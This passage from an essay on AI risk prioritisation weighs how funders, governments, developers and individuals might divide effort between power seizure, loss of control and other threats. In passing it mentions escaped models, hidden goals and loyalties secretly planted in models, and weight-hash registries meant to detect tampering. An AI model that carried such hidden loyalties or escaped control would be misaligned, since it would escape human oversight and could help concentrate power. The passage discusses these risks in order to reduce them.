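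The essay offers these ideas tentatively and says that some measures to improve the long-run future might conflict with preventing existential catastrophe. For example, requiring several governments to approve every major decision about AI would make a coup harder but might delay the response to an escaped model.

Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and it expects a wave of new donations to the field. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so it argues that money is worth more to them today than in two years. One of its teams plans specifically for AI arriving soon, while its other teams hedge across different dates. The case for spending soon seems justified for training people and building organisations, but it is weaker for expensive projects that depend on knowing what AI will look like in 2030.

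### Why the best division is a mixture

The calculation for one added person does not mean that everybody should work on power lock-in. The first people to join a field take the most promising projects, so those who join later add less. If each doubling of staff removes the same fraction of the risk, the value of an added person halves whenever the staff doubles.

With the figures in the table, the next person is better assigned to power lock-in than to loss of control until about 430 people work on power lock-in. After that, the best division sends roughly five new people to loss of control for every one who goes to power lock-in. Power lock-in would end up with less than a fifth of the people working on the two threats, even though it had the stronger claim to the next person at the start.

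If only one seizure in twenty became permanent, the same calculation would justify only 21 people, fewer than the 50 already in the field. A funder who thought the two assumptions equally likely should use the average chance of permanence, 52.5%, which gives about 225. That funder can conclude that the field should grow without settling the argument about permanence. But research on permanence is still valuable, because the answer varies so much that the findings could redirect hundreds of careers. Longview Philanthropy lists basic research on the threat among its priorities and expects current thinking about it to prove partly wrong.

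In a very small field, the tenth researcher may achieve more than the second did, because the first few have nobody to check their work and no employer who understands it. A funder who paid for one researcher on each of twenty neglected problems might get little from any of them. This supports funding a few well-staffed efforts rather than giving every possible danger an equal share.

The table also ignores how the threats affect one another. Someone who audits models for both hidden goals and secret loyalties should count in two rows. If someone's work against terrorism makes a coup easier, we should subtract that harm from the work's benefit. Longview Philanthropy asks applicants to consider such effects, including whether their work might increase the danger from power-seeking AI.

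### Governments, developers, funders and individuals

A government has a duty to the people it governs now, and it has far more money than any charity. Most of its spending on these threats should probably go to defence against disease and cyber attacks, which will save lives whether or not AI ever threatens the long-run future. Limits on the use of autonomous weapons cost little by comparison and mainly require legislators to agree. Because these limits must also restrain the head of government, legislatures and courts need their own expert staff.

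Governments also need people who can enforce the rules they already have. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Commission's code wanted the unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 staff. They cited Britain's AISI, which had recruited researchers from leading AI companies by hiring quickly and paying far more than government normally does.

A developer has less choice about its priorities, because it is the source of several of the dangers. Only the developer can keep a misaligned model under control during training, and it is best placed to stop its models from helping terrorists. It also has to prevent its own leaders from using its models to seize power. Longview Philanthropy mentions one method, in which an independent registry checks a "hash" of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. This would reveal tampering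 with an approved model, but not a loyalty that an executive had planted before approval, so the company would also need training records that outsiders could inspect. Longview warns that a state could misuse such systems to control how companies train their models.

A funder's best choice depends mainly on what other funders have left undone. A donor with $1 million could make a noticeable difference to work on seizure of power, where that sum would be a quarter of the $4 million round. A donor with $1 billion would soon run out of people to pay, since even $100 million would be $2 million for each person in a field of 50. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own shortage of staff is the main limit on what it can achieve. A large funder that wanted to expand a small field would therefore have to start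 with training and new organisations.

The source of funding also matters, because research on how AI companies might seize power needs some funders with no stake in those companies. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the areas covered by the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, and concentration of power is not among them. The omission may reflect other priorities, but researchers who depended on the foundation for money would have a reason to avoid the subject.

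An individual doesn't need to split their time among the threats, because different people can work on different ones. Personal ability matters more to an individual's choice. In the table, an added person does almost nine times as much good on power lock-in as on loss of control, but that assumes the person is equally able in both. A gifted machine-learning researcher who would be ten times as productive in alignment as in constitutional law should work on alignment. A virologist would probably do most good in biosecurity, and a lawyer who knows how armies buy weapons might be one of very few people able to write rules for military AI.

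80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the danger of concentrated power in mind while working on something else, because the field is young and badly executed plans could backfire. It thinks that people who are well placed to work on the problem directly should probably do so. But it suggests that anyone who doubts their own judgement on such a sensitive subject, or has nobody with good judgement to give them feedback, should probably choose a different problem.
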